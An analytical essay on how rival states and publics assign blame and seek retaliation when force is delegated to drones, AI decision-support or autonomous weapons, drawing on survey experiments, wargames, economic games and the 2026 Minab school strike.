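# How adversaries perceive force delegated to AI, and what that means for deterrence and escalation

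## What does it mean to hand force to a machine, and why might a rival react differently?

Force is delegated when a machine takes over part of the act from people, whether that is being present, choosing the target, or deciding to fire. Armed drones brought the practice into ordinary warfare, and AI is now extending it. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for building it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Governments have not agreed on rules. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

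Much of the debate about such weapons is about whether they are lawful or moral. How a rival reacts to them is a separate question, and discussing it requires some terms from the study of threats between states.

### Threats and how rivals read them

Ardania and Belmark are two invented neighbours. Ardania holds a small island that Belmark claims, and announces that it will sink any Belmark troopship that approaches. This is deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to do something by threatening to punish the act or make it fail. Belmark lands soldiers anyway, so Ardania demands that they leave within a week and bombs a fuel depot on Belmark's coast to show that worse will follow. This is compellence, which means persuading a rival to stop or undo something by threat or force. Coercion covers both.

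The distinction between deterrence and compellence goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling. Lonergan (2025) writes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that deterrence defends the status quo and has failed once anyone uses force, while compellence can include limited force. Lonergan adds that this is a Western distinction, and that Russian strategists treat deterrence as a continuum through peace and war. So two sides in the same crisis may disagree about which stage they have reached.

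Whether Belmark backs down depends partly on the credibility of Ardania's threat, meaning how likely Belmark's leaders think Ardania is to carry it out. A large part of credibility is resolve, Ardania's willingness to accept losses and risks to get its way. Belmark cannot see resolve directly, so it has to infer it from what Ardania does, such as making public promises that would be painful to break (tying hands) or paying in advance to station troops (sinking costs). Belmark's leaders also need some reassurance that Ardania will hold its fire if they comply. If they expect Ardania to sink their ships regardless, they have no reason to keep them in port.

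Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict or a widening of its scope, as when Belmark answers the depot strike by shelling an Ardanian city. Whether an act counts as escalation depends partly on who is judging, and the choice of weapon can matter as much as the damage. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles on an air-defence target for purely practical reasons, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

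### How much the machine does

Ardania has always watched its island with crewed patrol aircraft. It could hand some of that work to remotely piloted drones. A person would still fly the drone from a distance, watch the screen, pick the target and decide whether to fire, so the machine would replace only the crew's physical presence.

Ardania could also buy a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or actions to a human who formally decides. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, mention the target-recommending systems that Israel used in Gaza as a notorious example. They stress that people remain the final arbiters, but they also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. An officer who approves every recommendation may have little more than formal authority over the decision.

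Or Ardania could deploy an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. The closest thing to a common description comes from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, whose *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

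The difficult word is "select". According to a United Nations transcript, the experts assume that it matters who chose the particular targets. If Ardanian officers pick one formation of landing craft and fire a missile at it, people have selected the target. If they tell the missile to attack landing craft in general and it finds its own target, the system has selected it, even though people defined the category.

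These systems change two different things. A remotely piloted drone removes the person from danger, while decision support and autonomy remove the person, partly or wholly, from the decision. A pilot who flies over the island and bombs a target from a software-generated list faces the same risks as before but shares the decision with a machine. One aircraft can also combine both changes, since some drones can now evade defences and close in on a target by themselves. So a finding about remotely piloted drones mostly concerns how people react when no pilot is in danger, and it takes further evidence to show that they react the same way when a machine makes the decision.

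### Where the rival meets the machine

The machine may be the attacker. If an Ardanian weapon sinks a Belmark patrol boat and sailors drown, Belmark has to decide whom to blame and how hard to hit back.

The machine may instead be the target. If Belmark shoots down an Ardanian drone, this time Ardania must decide how to respond, having lost expensive hardware but no lives. If Belmark's commanders expect a mild response, they may shoot more readily than they would at a crewed plane.

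A state may also use a machine to carry out a threat. Suppose Ardania installs coastal batteries that automatically fire on any ship that crosses a certain line. The threat depends on whether Belmark believes the batteries will fire. Cold War planners faced a version of this with the Soviet Dead Hand, a system for automated nuclear retaliation. Lonergan thinks autonomy may make a threat more credible, provided Ardania can show Belmark what the system does. But it may also ruin Ardania's ability to reassure Belmark if Ardania cannot call the system off, or if Belmark merely suspects that it can't.

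Results about one of these roles don't necessarily apply to another. If a survey found that Ardanians shrug at the loss of a drone, we could not conclude that Belmarkers would shrug at deaths caused by a drone. The loss of the drone killed nobody, while the drone attack killed people without anyone on the attacking side risking anything.

### Why people hit back

When Belmark's sailors drown, people there may want to retaliate for two different reasons. The first is to prevent further harm and protect Belmark's reputation, because they think Ardania will do it again unless it faces consequences, and other neighbours are watching. The second is revenge, because they think Ardania killed their people and deserves to suffer for it, whether or not the suffering changes anything. The emotion behind revenge is ordinarily called anger.

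McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, make a similar distinction but sort the emotions differently. They call the forward-looking motive negative reciprocity. It is roughly proportional to the harm, aims to change the offender's behaviour, and is driven by anger, which can fade once the offender admits the wrong. Revenge, they argue, is driven by hatred. It tends to exceed the original injury, and only the other side's suffering satisfies it. They cite an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict in which inducing anger raised participants' support for compromise and inducing hatred lowered it. If they are right, a respondent who reports anger is not necessarily reporting a desire for revenge, and researchers may struggle to tell the two motives apart with a survey that measures only anger.

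They also think deterrence depends on the desire for revenge. A country that has just suffered a devastating nuclear strike gains nothing material by firing back, yet everyone expects it to, because everyone recognises the urge. Their case rests on evolutionary reasoning, which is hard to test directly. But it suggests why the reaction to machines matters before any shot is fired. If an attack by a machine provokes less fury, and attackers learn this, they have less to fear.

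If the missile picked its own target, the backward-looking motive of revenge could easily produce a softer response, because revenge needs a culprit. Belmarkers may wonder whether anyone in Ardania meant to kill those sailors or whether something malfunctioned. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders who credit machines with agency will excuse themselves from moral responsibility. A victim who made the same mistake would also excuse the enemy's leaders.

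The same motive could also have the opposite effect. Some people will find the attack more insulting or more frightening than an ordinary one because Ardania did not bother to have a person decide. Mobley (2015), a doctoral dissertation on revenge between states, argues that governments are more likely to respond disproportionately when an attack violates norms about the conduct of war or provokes greater fear. An attack by an autonomous weapon could plausibly do both.

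As a baseline, the forward-looking motive gives Belmark no reason to react differently to a machine's attack. The same state launched the weapon, the same sailors are dead, and Belmark has the same need to stop the next attack. But if the sinking was a malfunction, Ardania had no policy of attacking boats for Belmark to deter, and an apology and a credible repair might be enough. On the other hand, a state that risks no crews can attack often without losing its own people, so Belmark may decide that only a heavier blow will deter Ardania.

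So a weaker, an equal and a stronger response are all plausible. Asking people how much retaliation they want will show which of these happens, but not why. To learn why, researchers also have to ask about blame, anger, fear and the expected risk of further attacks, and see which of them change with the desire to retaliate.

### How researchers test it

History offers few clean tests because no two real attacks differ only in whether a machine carried them out. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, since a rival that does nothing may have been stopped by a threat or may never have planned to act. By contrast, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that a state that gives in to compellence does so in public. Researchers therefore build artificial cases.

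In a survey experiment, respondents read randomly assigned versions of a scenario. For example, half of a group of 1,000 adults in Belmark might read a news story in which an Ardanian crew sinks the patrol boat, while the other half read the same story, except that an autonomous weapon sinks it. Because the groups are assigned at random, they should be alike on average in age, politics and temperament. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to whether a crew or an autonomous weapon sank the boat.

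Suppose 60% of the first group want an air strike in return, against 52% of the second (these figures are made up). Support is 8 percentage points lower in the second group, which is about 13 percent less than the first group's 60%. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 6 points either way, so the true effect is probably between 2 and 14 points. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same result could easily be luck. Even if the effect is real, a majority in both groups wants the strike, so a government can still be under the same pressure to bomb.

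It also matters which country respondents live in. Asking Ardanians about their own side's weapon is reasonable, but their answers reveal little about how Belmark would see it. Members of the public may react differently from cabinet ministers, which is one reason for using wargames.

In a wargame, people play decision-makers in a simulated crisis and choose what to do. Many wargames are exploratory. In one that RAND, an American research organisation, described in 2020, players set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, a move that a questionnaire writer might never have thought to ask about. But a single game cannot show how the same players would have behaved if one element had been different.

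*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports on games run in 2023 that tried to fix this by borrowing from survey experiments. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear-armed state defending its ally Orange against a nuclear rival, Purple. The organisers randomly assigned them to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group's intelligence estimate showed how capable Purple's AI was.

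Purple's moves were scripted, so it escalated whatever the players did. The first round was a crisis short of war, in which each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at Orange's bases, killing four Green advisers along with Orange personnel. In the third, it struck Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and airfields with conventional weapons.

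The two groups' choices in that round showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of measure. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but 29 people is a small sample for that conclusion. With about 15 in each room, the gap between the groups would have had to reach something like 35 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the game would have missed an effect of the size that a survey experiment can detect. The game also varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, and Purple fired the same missiles in both rooms.

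## Whom do people blame when a machine does the killing?

When a soldier kills someone on a state's orders, people can blame the soldier, the officer who gave the order, the leader who started the fighting, or the whole country. With an autonomous weapon, there is no soldier to blame, but people can also blame the machine or the company that built it. If an Ardanian autonomous weapon sinks a Belmark patrol boat, the strength of Belmark's grievance against Ardania depends partly on whether the blame that would have gone to a soldier passes up to the commanders, falls on the machine, or disappears.

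Lawyers have mostly worried that no one will be held responsible. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees that anyone will answer for the harm fully autonomous weapons cause, and that commanders and manufacturers would escape liability. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. But ordinary people can blame someone even when the law doesn't, and researchers have run experiments to see whom they blame.

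### Responsibility in a war between two states

Zernova and Rodionova (2025), in *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones*, surveyed Russians in March 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They wanted a conflict between two states because most earlier experiments had set a state against terrorists, so respondents knew in advance which side was the villain. They recruited people through the online platform Yandex.Toloka for a modest payment. Of the 1,888 who agreed to take part, they kept 1,103 after removing those who did not finish, failed attention checks or took suspiciously long.

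Each respondent read eight short descriptions, drawn at random from a pool of 48 that covered every combination of eight missions, three actors and two sides. The missions included a fire attack, an air attack, defence, reconnaissance, peacekeeping and one non-military task, collecting soil on the Moon. The actor was a human, a remotely piloted drone or a drone with AI, from either the respondent's own country or the opposing one.

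After each description, respondents rated the actor's agency and responsibility from 0 to 10. Agency meant how freely and independently the actor decided. Responsibility meant how far the actor was responsible for the act and aware of its consequences. The average gaps between the actors were as follows.

| Comparison | Gap in responsibility | Gap in agency |
|---|---|---|
| Human above AI drone | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
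| Human above remotely piloted drone | 6.0 points | 4.0 points |
| AI drone above remotely piloted drone | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

Respondents saw an AI drone as somewhat freer than a remotely piloted one but gave it hardly any more responsibility. The 0.3-point difference is 3% of the scale, and it is statistically significant only because respondents supplied nearly 9,000 ratings.

These scores don't quite measure blame. On average, the type of mission made no significant difference to responsibility, so respondents held an actor about as responsible for collecting Moon soil as for bombing someone. Since collecting soil isn't wrong, respondents seem to have been rating who did the deed rather than who deserves punishment for it. Half of the responsibility rating also depended on whether respondents thought the actor was aware of the consequences, and most people would score any drone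 low on that.

Russian respondents assigned slightly more responsibility to their own side's actors than to the enemy's, by 0.12 points, although Zernova and Rodionova had expected the opposite. The difference fell short of the strict 1% threshold the researchers had set. Respondents also rated their own side's actors as slightly freer, by 0.18 points. The gap between humans and machines did not differ significantly between the two sides, so respondents apparently did not apply a special rule to an enemy's drones. This result is useful because so few experiments cover an enemy's machines.

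### The people the survey left out

Zernova and Rodionova asked only about the actor that carried out the mission, not about how much responsibility belonged to the drone's operator, the commander who sent it, the political leader or the state. The score for the remotely piloted drone is therefore hard to interpret, because a respondent who blames the pilot entirely would give the aircraft a score near zero, and the pilot's share would go unrecorded. Zernova and Rodionova suspect that people shift some responsibility from humans to autonomous drones, but they acknowledge that their design cannot show it.

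Suppose an Ardanian crew sinks the patrol boat, and Belmarkers rate the crew's responsibility 8 out of 10 and the Ardanian admiral's 7. (These numbers are made up.) The next time, an autonomous weapon sinks a boat, and Belmarkers rate the machine's responsibility 2. If they still give the admiral 7, Ardania has gained very little, because Belmark was always going to retaliate against Ardania rather than one crew. If the admiral's score falls to 4, delegation has reduced the blame on the people who ordered the attack. The score could also rise to 9, because the crew is no longer there to share the blame and the admiral chose to release a weapon that nobody was steering. The Russian results are compatible with all three outcomes.

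Human Rights Watch makes a point that favours the third. It says that punishing a guilty individual gives victims some satisfaction and helps avoid collective blame. If there is no individual to punish, victims may blame the whole country. Using a machine would then expose the country to more blame, which would matter a great deal between states, where retaliation usually falls on people who had nothing to do with the original attack.

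### Does the machine take blame away from people?

Several experiments outside Russia did ask about more than one party. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, began with accidents in ordinary workplaces. They showed 145 internet users descriptions of equipment injuring someone, for example by driving a metal rod into the shoulder of a car-factory worker. Half of the descriptions called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and half called it a "machine", but they were otherwise identical.

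Merely calling the equipment a robot rather than a machine raised the blame it received by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.35 points in a repeat of the experiment with 143 other people. Respondents attributed more of a mind to a robot than to a machine, which accounted for a good part of the extra blame. But in the first experiment, the label had no detectable effect on blame for the manager in charge of safety (a difference of 0.03 points).

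In their third experiment, a commanding officer orders an operator to send an armed robot into a compound during a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fires its machine gun in circumstances that the story leaves unclear, and a girl later dies of her wounds. Half of the 282 respondents read that the robot had advanced sensors and needed little oversight, and the other half read about a cruder robot. All of them then assigned blame for the girl's death on a scale from 1 to 7.

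| Who gets the blame | Cruder robot | More advanced robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| The operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| The commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |

Respondents blamed the more advanced robot more, and blamed the humans about as much either way. The operator's score fell slightly, but the drop is well within what chance would produce. The officer's score did not change, though with a sample of this size a true shift of up to about 0.4 points in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Respondents seem to have added blame for the robot to the blame for the people, instead of dividing a fixed amount among all three.

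However, a robot did the shooting in both versions. Dawtry and Callan found that a better robot doesn't protect the officer from blame any more than a worse one does, but they didn't test whether the officer would have drawn more blame if a soldier had pulled the trigger. That comparison matters most to a state deciding whether to replace its soldiers.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, compared machines with people. They recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each read one scenario, set in either medicine or war, in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm. The scenario described the agent as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Respondents rated the agent and other parties that existing law could hold liable, such as the supervisor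 and the manufacturer.

On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, respondents gave humans an average of 2.34 for responsibility and 2.41 for deserved punishment. They gave AI programs and robots 1.48 and 1.42, a bit more than half as much. These averages pool the war and medicine scenarios.

Respondents wanted to punish the machines but doubted that it would achieve much. On a scale from −2 to 2, they averaged −0.89 when asked whether punishing the machine would satisfy the demand for retribution, and −0.75 when asked whether it would deter future offences. The philosopher John Danaher calls the first problem a retribution gap. People look for a culprit who deserves to suffer, and a machine can't be one. If Belmarkers feel this too, destroying the weapon that sank their boat won't satisfy their demand for retribution.

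Respondents also held a supervisor less responsible when the system was completely autonomous than when it was supervised, but they held all the other associated parties more responsible. This suggests that in a navy, the officer watching the screen would get less blame, and whoever built the weapon or approved its use would get more. If Ardania built its own weapon, all of those people are Ardanian, and Belmark's grievance against Ardania as a whole may be as strong as before. If Ardania bought the weapon abroad, some of the blame may fall on the foreign builder instead.

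James Igoe Walsh, a political scientist, asked about leaders directly in a survey experiment on political accountability for autonomous weapons. Respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused the harm, along with its designers and programmers. This is the closest anyone has come to filling the gap in the Russian study, and it suggests that leaders can't easily shift the blame to the machine. Choosing the weapon may even count against them, since *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that the public in all nine countries surveyed supported fully autonomous lethal force less than any other military use of AI.

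One set of results points the other way. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, and found that people blamed humans and machines equally for breaking the same rule. In their third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. This pattern would occur if people had a fixed amount of blame to divide, which is the condition under which a machine could shield its owner.

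The two patterns may be compatible. Dawtry and Callan's respondents learned only that the robot was more capable, and the circumstances of the shooting stayed murky. Meier and colleagues told people which agent had violated a norm. People may ease off one party only when they have a definite reason to think that another party did wrong. If so, Ardania would not get a shield merely by using an autonomous weapon. It would need to persuade Belmark that the weapon had gone wrong, and Belmark has every reason to doubt an excuse that comes from the attacker. (Whether such accident claims reduce the desire to retaliate is a separate matter.)

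### People disagree about whether a machine can be guilty

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 participants on what raises or lowers blame for AI systems that make consequential decisions about people, and for the systems' developers and users. Whether a system could explain its decisions didn't affect how much participants blamed any of the three, unless the explanation was openly discriminatory. In that case, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. Blame for developers depended largely on whether the decision seemed unfair, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed.

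Whether people blamed the machine depended on whether they thought blaming machines made sense. Those who thought so blamed the system as much as they blamed the humans, and the others declined to blame it. The 2021 survey is consistent with this. Its answers on punishing machines had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.28, compared with 0.82 for punishing humans, on a four-point scale that allows at most 1.5. So a middling average score for a machine probably comes from many people who give it nothing and many who give it a lot, with fewer in between.

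A similar split appears in a military setting. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, ran three surveys about a strike on a terrorist compound. Launching a missile would put a child's life at risk, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. The decision fell to an AI agent, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot. While 72% of respondents were comfortable morally judging the AI, only 51% were comfortable judging the autonomous drone. Among those willing to judge, more than 80% said the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding.

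People held the pilot and the two machines to the same standard but blamed the pilot differently from the machines for launching or cancelling the strike. Malle and colleagues attribute the difference to the chain of command. People see a pilot as having superiors who can provide a justification for the pilot's actions, but they less readily see a machine as part of such a structure.

This could matter for a rival, though that is an extrapolation. A Belmarker who sees an Ardanian pilot as a subordinate will blame whoever gave the order. Someone who sees the machine as a lone decision-maker has less reason to blame the people behind it. That protection from blame would depend on how people see the machine, and a Belmark government that wanted support for retaliation could easily correct their view by reminding them who had switched the weapon on.

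Most of these respondents were Americans or Britons judging as bystanders, and many of the scenarios involved a terrorist. None of the studies measured how much people blame a foreign state as a whole. However, they suggest that people who blame the machine usually still blame the humans in charge of it, so using a machine is unlikely to shield those humans from blame completely.

### The school in Minab

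A real case has since tested how an adversary assigns blame. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Frankel (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war in the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*. A UN mission reported 157 deaths (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175 deaths, most of them children.

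The campaign relied on Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir. According to Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?*, Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets that day, including the school. Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, so a human should have made the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had done so at Minab, but he could not confirm it because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

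Other claims about Maven's part in the strike rest on anonymous sources. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in the unpublished review, reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The system was apparently working from an outdated record. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed and US military intelligence had not properly updated its file. The officials also cited old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. If they are right, the software passed on a human error that analysts then failed to catch.

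Americans and other outsiders have disagreed about the culprit:

- **The software.** Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, put AI in the headline of a partisan newsletter, although the text beneath lists the same mixture of human and technical failures that Bloomberg did. In March, a Ukrainian drone developer had already said that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*.
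- **The intelligence.** Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike alongside AI-assisted targeting, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- **The US government.** The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a charge that only people can face. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress were pressing for the inquiry's results. Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, accused the Trump administration of stonewalling.
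- **Iran.** President Trump publicly blamed Iran for the strike before the US investigation was close to finished.

Trump's accusation shows that a government can avoid blame by denying that it fired the missile, which is simpler than blaming an algorithm. In September, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). But it had tightened its targeting procedures, partly by using more AI to check its intelligence.

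Iran's state media focused on American officials and the US military rather than AI. In July, Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) said that the strike had "martyred 168 civilians". The broadcaster filed the story under "war crime" and the names of Trump, Hegseth and US Central Command, which ran the operation, but not under AI, Maven or Palantir. In September, news of the Pentagon's findings gave Iran an opportunity to attack American AI, but the summary of Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) emphasized that US officials had known within hours that their own military was responsible.

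This fits the experiments in which participants still blame people when a machine is involved. It also fits Lima and colleagues' 2021 finding that a supervisor bears more of the blame when the system is supervised, as Maven was supposed to be. But the case is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody can say how Iran would have reacted if analysts had picked the school without software, and 150 deaths in a school would presumably have produced the same headlines. A government at war also gains more by accusing an enemy president than by accusing a database, so Press TV's accusations may not match what Iranian leaders or ordinary Iranians privately think.

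## Does an attack by a machine provoke more retaliation than one by people?

Blame does not determine how hard people want to retaliate. A Belmarker who holds Ardania's admiral fully responsible for the sunken patrol boat may still want a milder or harsher response than if a human crew had fired.

The argument for a milder response is that people want revenge on those who meant to harm them, and they see less intent in machines. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the organisation responsible. Psychologists in China also found that people had less desire to punish an algorithm for discriminating, and linked this to the belief that algorithms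 lack free will.

How human the machine seems also affects how inclined people are to retaliate. Yam et al. (2022) had robot supervisors give people negative feedback. When the robot seemed more human, people thought it had more agency, felt more abused and were more inclined to retaliate by powering it down. So a faceless missile might provoke less anger than a talking robot, even if both run the same software.

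The opposite argument is that killing by machine is an insult. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) notes that people considered ranged weapons cowardly for much of antiquity. An Ardanian weapon that kills sailors while every Ardanian is safe at home is open to the same charge. A Lebanese news editor told P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, that ordinary people saw drones as a sign that the Israelis and Americans were cowards.

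This anger would probably fall on the leaders who chose the weapon. Respondents in a 2021 study by Lima and colleagues doubted that punishing a machine would satisfy anyone, and Eng and Yam found in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* that people feel less sense of justice after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. Belmarkers may therefore prefer to bomb the admiral's headquarters.

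The two arguments differ over which decision people consider. Nobody in Ardania chose to kill those particular sailors when the weapon fired, so the sinking resembles an accident. But someone had deliberately sent out a weapon that would pick its own targets.

### The missing experiment

A survey experiment that varied only whether a crew or an autonomous weapon carried out the attack would test the two arguments directly. No published experiment seems to have done this for an attack by one state on another.

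Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations describes a survey in which Americans read about attacks on the United States. The attacks differ in their targets and in whether they are conventional or nuclear, but not in whether a person or a machine carries them out. Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 Americans about strikes by their own side. Respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical, biological and finally nuclear weapons, even when the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success were the same. So the type of weapon alone can affect people's judgement, at least when their own country uses it.

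The closest experiment on how victims react compares cyberattacks with conventional ones. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, 2021) showed 2,028 people in three countries television news reports of terrorist attacks of both kinds. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation, and they did so by making people angry. The attacker's absence evidently does not prevent anger once people have died. But a human hacker still decides to launch a cyberattack, so the experiment offers little evidence about how people would react if a machine made that decision.

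### Punishing delegated harm in the laboratory

The best evidence about removing people from the decision comes from games played for small sums of money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Both get nothing if the offer is rejected, so a player who rejects a low offer gives up money to punish the proposer.

In 1995 the psychologist Sally Blount asked players for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. They demanded just under $3 on average when the other player had chosen the split and stood to gain from it, but only about $1.20 when a computer had drawn the split at random. The other player kept the rest in both cases, so people were apparently punishing the decision to be unfair more than the unequal split itself.

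A human go-between can also take the punishment. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let a player choose between an equal split among four people and one that favoured two of them at the others' expense, or leave the choice to a second player. When the second player chose the unequal split, the losers directed most of their punishment at that player rather than at the one who had delegated. If people treated machines the same way, an autonomous weapon would protect Ardania's leaders from punishment.

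Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether a machine protects its user better than a person does. In their experiment, 149 participants at a German university solved ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine whether somebody else got a bonus. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm with the same error rate for the rest. The person affected specified in advance how much to raise or cut the decision-maker's pay for each possible outcome, up to 40 units (€4). After a failure, the average changes in pay were as follows.

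| Who made the mistake | Group with a human delegate | Group with an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | +7.29 units | +8.53 units |
| The delegate | +8.26 units | +12.96 units |

People who relied on a faulty algorithm earned about 4.4 units more than people who made the mistake themselves, a statistically significant difference. People who relied on a human delegate earned only about 1 unit more, which could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues concluded that machines may help people evade punishment.

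The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The most important comparison, between the two kinds of delegate, is 12.96 against 8.26. That gap is less than 5 units, and with about 75 people in each group and answers this scattered, chance alone could produce a gap of around 7. Even after a failure, the average participant still gave a reward. The failures were also honest mistakes that nobody profited from, so they resemble a malfunction more than an attack.

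Later experiments gave the machine a human owner who kept the winnings. In Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues' *Ultimatum Bargaining*, people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but they were more willing to give up their own money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. That could reflect generosity as well as spite, but it suggests that people respond to the person behind the machine.

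In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) had 2,905 people play five such games, and ChatGPT made the other player's decisions in some of them. Players trusted their partner 73% of the time when the partner decided personally, and 62% when ChatGPT decided. In the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if they cooperate, cooperation fell from 57% to 49%. When players could not tell whether ChatGPT was involved, they treated their partners as well as they treated people who decided for themselves.

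Most of these choices show distrust rather than revenge, since the partner had not yet done anything wrong. But *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two 2025 papers, one from Dvorak's team, in which people were more willing to reject unfair ultimatum offers from an AI than from a human. Blount found the opposite, most likely because Blount's computer chose offers at random, whereas the newer AI systems bargain for someone who will collect the money.

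Niszczota and Antoniou also measured what people think is acceptable. They told 1,153 Britons about a person who could share £10 with a stranger, and who either chose the split or left it to an AI. Participants rated every split from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and earned a bonus if they matched the most common answer. When the AI had chosen, giving the stranger £4 scored 0.21 lower and an equal split scored 0.20 lower, so people seem to have objected to the delegation even when it harmed nobody.

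However, the objection did not make harsher punishment acceptable. When 1,505 Americans judged whether someone may reject an offer in the ultimatum game, they were more tolerant of rejecting an AI's offer than a person's, but almost only when the offer was generous. There was no reliable difference for stingy offers. Similarly, Belmarkers might resent Ardania's use of an autonomous weapon without thinking that it justifies a bigger air strike.

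An autonomous weapon acts on behalf of a state, so the newer games are a closer comparison than Blount's lottery. They give Ardania little reason to expect leniency. But only a few pounds were at stake, and nobody knows whether a slight dislike of delegation would grow or disappear after sailors had died.

### Did drone strikes create more enemies?

The United States began drone strikes in Pakistan in 2004 and carried out more than 400, and researchers have argued for years about how people reacted to them. Many critics said the strikes recruited more militants than they killed. In 2013 Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who had commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that people hated drone strikes "on a visceral level", even people who had never seen one.

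The political scientist Aqil Shah interviewed residents of North Waziristan, the district that drone strikes hit hardest, and about four in five supported the strikes. Shah found little or no evidence that the strikes drove militant recruitment, and pointed instead to political and economic grievances, forced recruitment by militants, and repression by the Pakistani state. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people with reason to hate the militants may have been easier to find.

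Statistical studies disagree too. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found that strikes between 2007 and 2011 coincided with fewer and less deadly militant attacks. But the Americans presumably did not strike at random, and whatever led them to strike may also have affected how often militants attacked. To address this problem, Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter used changes in wind, which affect the number of strikes for reasons unrelated to the militants' plans because strong gusts make drones harder to fly. They estimated that the 420 strikes they examined between 2006 and 2016 caused 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan in that period. They also found signs of rising anti-American feeling after strikes.

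None of this evidence isolates the effect of using a machine. The statistical studies compare more strikes with fewer strikes, and a crewed bomber that killed the same people might have provoked the same backlash. Shah's interviews come closest, because residents compared drones with the Pakistani army's offensives. They preferred the drones, which did far less damage to their homes. The amount of harm seems to have mattered more to them than whether a drone caused it.

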